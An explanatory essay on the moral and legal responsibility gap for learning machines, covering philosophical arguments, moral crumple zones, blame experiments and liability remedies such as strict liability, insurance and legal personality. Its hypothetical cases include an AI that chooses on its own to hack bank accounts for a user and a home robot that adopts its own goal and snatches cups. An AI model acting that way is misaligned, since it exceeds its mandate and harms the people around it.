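The law can usually make someone pay for an injury, but that person may not be to blame for it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn while they work will sometimes cause harm for which no person deserves blame. In one of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around a flat, and runs into a small child, injuring him. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

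### The argument

Matthias begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If someone burns down her house with a candle, she is to blame, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame. By telling the user what a product will do, the maker hands control of it to her. A machine that changes its own behaviour after sale disrupts this arrangement, because no manual can describe what it will later learn.

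Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they couldn't control what the machine learned. The commander's orders influenced but didn't determine its choice of target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

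The combined argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The makers and users of learning machines sometimes lack that foresight or control.
3. The machine can't deserve blame.
4. Some harms will therefore have nobody to blame.

Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing. Sparrow's conclusion rests on the ethics of war, so it doesn't show that a breakfast robot is unethical.

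### Blame, answerability and compensation

People are to blame if they have done wrong without a good excuse, answerable if they owe others an explanation, and under a duty to compensate if they owe others money. The argument is about excuses, so it applies mainly to blame. The robot dog's maker may have a good excuse for the injury and still owe the parents an explanation of why it let the dog try out new gaits near children.

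Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that the makers of such machines can't be liable either. This goes too far, because even a careful maker can be liable for a defective product. In one of Matthias's own examples, a technician steers a Mars rover by radio through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, which it can spread through taxes or insurance. The resident's medical bills could be paid in the same way.

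### What makers and users can foresee

The second premise looks weaker once we distinguish a particular accident from a kind of accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 breakfast robots in homes, each serving one hot drink a day, and that one drink in a million scalds someone. The company can expect three or four scalds a year, even though it can't know who will get hurt. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But we would still blame a person who shot across a busy street without knowing whom she would hit.

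Van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals, which people can live with even though they can't predict everything an animal will do. An animal's body, past behaviour and surroundings all limit what it is likely to do next. A maker can use the same approach with a robot. If the robot's arm is too weak to break a finger, the maker can rule out broken fingers without knowing what the robot will learn.

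Another objection is that people choose to use machines they can't predict. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make real choices but aren't fully responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller draw the opposite lesson, because the adults who arm the children are plainly responsible for the killings. They add that giving a learner driver the keys and letting her drive alone is negligent, even if she can almost drive.

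This works well when the decision to use the machine was careless. If a company tested its robot thoroughly, and the robot scalds people less often than human carers do, renting it out may have been reasonable. The company is answerable for that decision and may owe compensation, but it is hard to see what it did wrong.

Matthias could reply that many useful machines have to learn while in use. He describes lifts in a 90-floor tower that must adapt when a conference fills one floor for a week. A breakfast robot has less need to learn this way. Its maker could confine learning to the laboratory and test each new version before sending it to homes. The robot would adapt less well to the resident's habits, but the maker could better predict what it might do. When makers choose the less predictable design, their lack of foresight is partly their own doing.

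### Assigning responsibility in advance

Simpson and Müller describe how engineers and regulators already divide responsibility for dangerous structures. Every structure has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it has to be, given its benefits, the cost of making it safer and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose a bridge with a five-tonne limit collapses. If someone drove a seven-tonne lorry across it, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder and probably the inspector are responsible. But if the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years, and making the bridge strong enough to withstand it would have wasted money needed elsewhere, the collapse may be nobody's fault.

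For the breakfast robot, a regulator could set a maximum rate of scalds and the conditions in which the robot must meet it. The maker would be responsible for building the robot to that standard, and the rental firm for using it only in those conditions. If they all did their jobs and a cup still slipped, the burn would be an ordinary accident.

One burn can't show whether the robot met the standard. Simpson and Müller make the same point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets it, so regulators need records from many users. They also accept that the drug company may owe that patient compensation even if nobody is to blame.

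Whoever sets the tolerance level also decides how many injuries will count as nobody's fault, so the level has to be fair to the people at risk. For weapons, Simpson and Müller require that civilians face less danger than they would from human soldiers, and that the danger be as low as technology allows. A similar rule for the robot in the flat would compare it with a human carer, and would have to protect a visiting nurse as well as the family who chose the robot.

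Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is responsible. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave no one responsible, so part of the disagreement is about how often this would happen. If a learning robot occasionally scalded someone and no one was to blame, that would be no stranger than any other kitchen accident. But if most injuries from learning robots were blameless, people would have a good reason to keep them out of their homes.

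Both sides suspect that whether a system chooses its own goals affects who can be responsible for its actions. Sparrow says that a fully autonomous agent acts for goals it has in some sense chosen, so nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Simpson and Müller conjecture that engineers lose the relevant control once a system can decide on its own goals, although their argument doesn't depend on this.

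The first time a robot of the model that adopted its own aim of a spotless kitchen snatches a cup, the maker might be excused, because it may have had no idea that this would happen. Once customers have reported the behaviour, the maker can foresee the next case and can send an update. If it does nothing, it is to blame, even though nobody assigned the goal.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, which the table applies to the breakfast robot.

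| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted that the robot would snatch the cup |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The technician who set up the robot can't tell the resident why it took her cup |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A council lends robots to pensioners but can't say how the supplier's software decides when to call for help |
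| Active responsibility | People who recognize their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Managers track how many meals the robots serve and ignore complaints about snatched cups |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists because they treat the responsibility gap as new and intractable, and Simpson and Müller deflationists because they treat it as a false problem. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view, both sides concentrate on culpability. A tolerance level may settle who is to blame for a burn without helping the technician explain it. The two also criticize "solutionists", who expect a single technical or legal fix to be enough. For example, software that explains its decisions would help the technician only if her employer also gave her time to talk to the resident.

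Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organizations have long caused harm through many small decisions, none of which looks blameworthy by itself. The breakfast robot adds to this problem because its maker, the model supplier, the rental firm and the son each control a different part of what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, for meaningful human control.

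If people can rely on having a good excuse, they have less reason to prevent harm. Citing the philosopher John Danaher, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that people who want someone to blame may look for a scapegoat.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases in which people blame someone who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by the ethnographers' organization EPIC, in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

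The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019 prosecutors said they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case isn't a pure example because she was watching a video instead of the road, but crash investigators had also criticized Uber's safety decisions.

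A purer case would be a remote worker who approves requests from robots in forty homes. Suppose a robot asks whether it may carry a pan past the resident, and the worker sees one blurred image and clicks "approve" because ten other robots are waiting. She is easy to blame because her name is in the log, but her employer decided how many robots she would cover and what she would see. A company could add an approval step mainly to have someone to blame. An investigator should therefore find out what the worker could have known and done in the time she had.

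The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can occur in the same accident. The maker and the rental firm might each have a plausible excuse, and the worker might take the blame because she was the last person to touch the controls.

### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people in Britain and the United States judge such cases. Participants read a fictional report in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. In the first experiment, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose on its own to hack the accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses.

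The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. Each participant read one of three versions. In one, the user told the AI to hack the bank. In another, he asked only for money. In the last, he only mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided to get rich to gain influence. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, but their final groups total 162.

| What the AI decided | Causality, AI | Causality, user | Blame, AI | Blame, user |
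|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Responsibility shifted from the user to the AI once the AI chose the crime. The causality ratings did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI had also chosen the goal, although groups of about 50 could miss a small effect. If the result holds more widely, the public cares less than Sparrow does about whether an AI chooses its own goals. In the last version, the user received a blame rating of 49, though he had only talked about his plans.

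The third experiment swapped the roles. When a person hacked the bank on an AI's orders, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 83 to 57. They had also held the human more responsible when he gave the order.

The last two experiments added other parties to the version in which the AI chose the means. When participants read that the developer had skipped its security tests, they gave the developer about 82 for causality and the AI 73, while the user's rating fell from 51 to 38. When they instead read about an AI divided into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, they gave the tool 78, the model 69 and the user 25. A lawyer could divide a robot into its foundation model and its movement skills in the same way, so a jury's view of the son might depend on how the lawyer described the robot.

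Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people causally responsible. The results are evidence against the prediction that people will stop blaming one another when machines act autonomously. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking who deserves blame, rather than whom people actually blame, and Elish was worried that the public would readily blame people who had little control.

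The experiments also involved a deliberate crime and no robots, so people might judge a spilled cup differently. Carro and Lagnado describe earlier findings as mixed. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the humans less than the automated systems, while in a healthcare study they judged the two about equally.

### Making someone answer for the robot

A legislature could make a robot's operator strictly liable, so that the operator pays for the harm the robot does even if no one was careless. The breakfast robot's operator would be the rental firm, which profits from the robot, keeps its maintenance records and can stop the whole fleet. The main objection is that the firm would pay for faults in a model it can't inspect, so it would need a right to recover the money from the robot's maker or the model supplier. A family that ran its own robot would also count as an operator, and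 might be unable to pay.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such reforms can neglect moral responsibility. A firm could treat burns as a business expense and never investigate their causes. Strict liability would still apply if the robot had set its own goal, as long as the law covered all harm the robot caused. A law limited to harm done during assigned tasks would not cover the robot that snatches cups.

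**Compulsory insurance or a fund.** Van Lier and colleagues suggest insurance schemes that compensate people when a home robot malfunctions. They also suggest requiring licences for some robots, as for exotic pets, and having a team remove faulty robots from homes. If each scald caused €40,000 of losses, the 10,000 robots in the invented example above would cause about €146,000 of harm a year, or less than €15 per robot. A fund could compensate people harmed by uninsured robots.

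Insurance is harder to price when every robot runs the same software. If a bad update made one robot in a hundred scald someone in the same week, the losses would be €4 million. Cheap cover could also make companies less careful, unless premiums rose with the number of injuries. A robot that learned its own goal through software that worked as designed may not have "malfunctioned", so the policy should cover injuries caused by the robot, whatever the reason.

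Ferreira requires every AI agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down, directly or through an operator. Like the limits in a mandate, the shutdown mechanism has to be outside the part of the system that learns. Ownership can change, so the duty has to pass to each new owner.

Ferreira notes that if an agent acts under nobody's mandate, switching it off may be the only direct control left. Requiring someone to acknowledge responsibility for a robot therefore suits self-directed goals better than the other remedies do, but it does less for a person who has already suffered a burn. An owner may learn of a dangerous habit only after the first injury, and a company that owns many robots could have no assets to pay the victim. The requirement therefore needs to be backed by insurance.

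**Legal personality.** In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options for robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The idea had a precedent, since a company is already a legal person that can own property and be sued.

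In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. They wrote that a legal status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights. They also rejected a status modelled on companies, because a company has people who represent and direct it. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

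If a robot had legal personality, someone would still have to supply the money to pay the resident, which makes the robot's personality an elaborate form of insurance. This is true even of a robot that sets its own goals, such as keeping the kitchen spotless, though such a robot might seem best suited to legal personality because no person chose its goals. If the law let the resident sue only the robot, she could recover no more than its owner or maker had put in its account.
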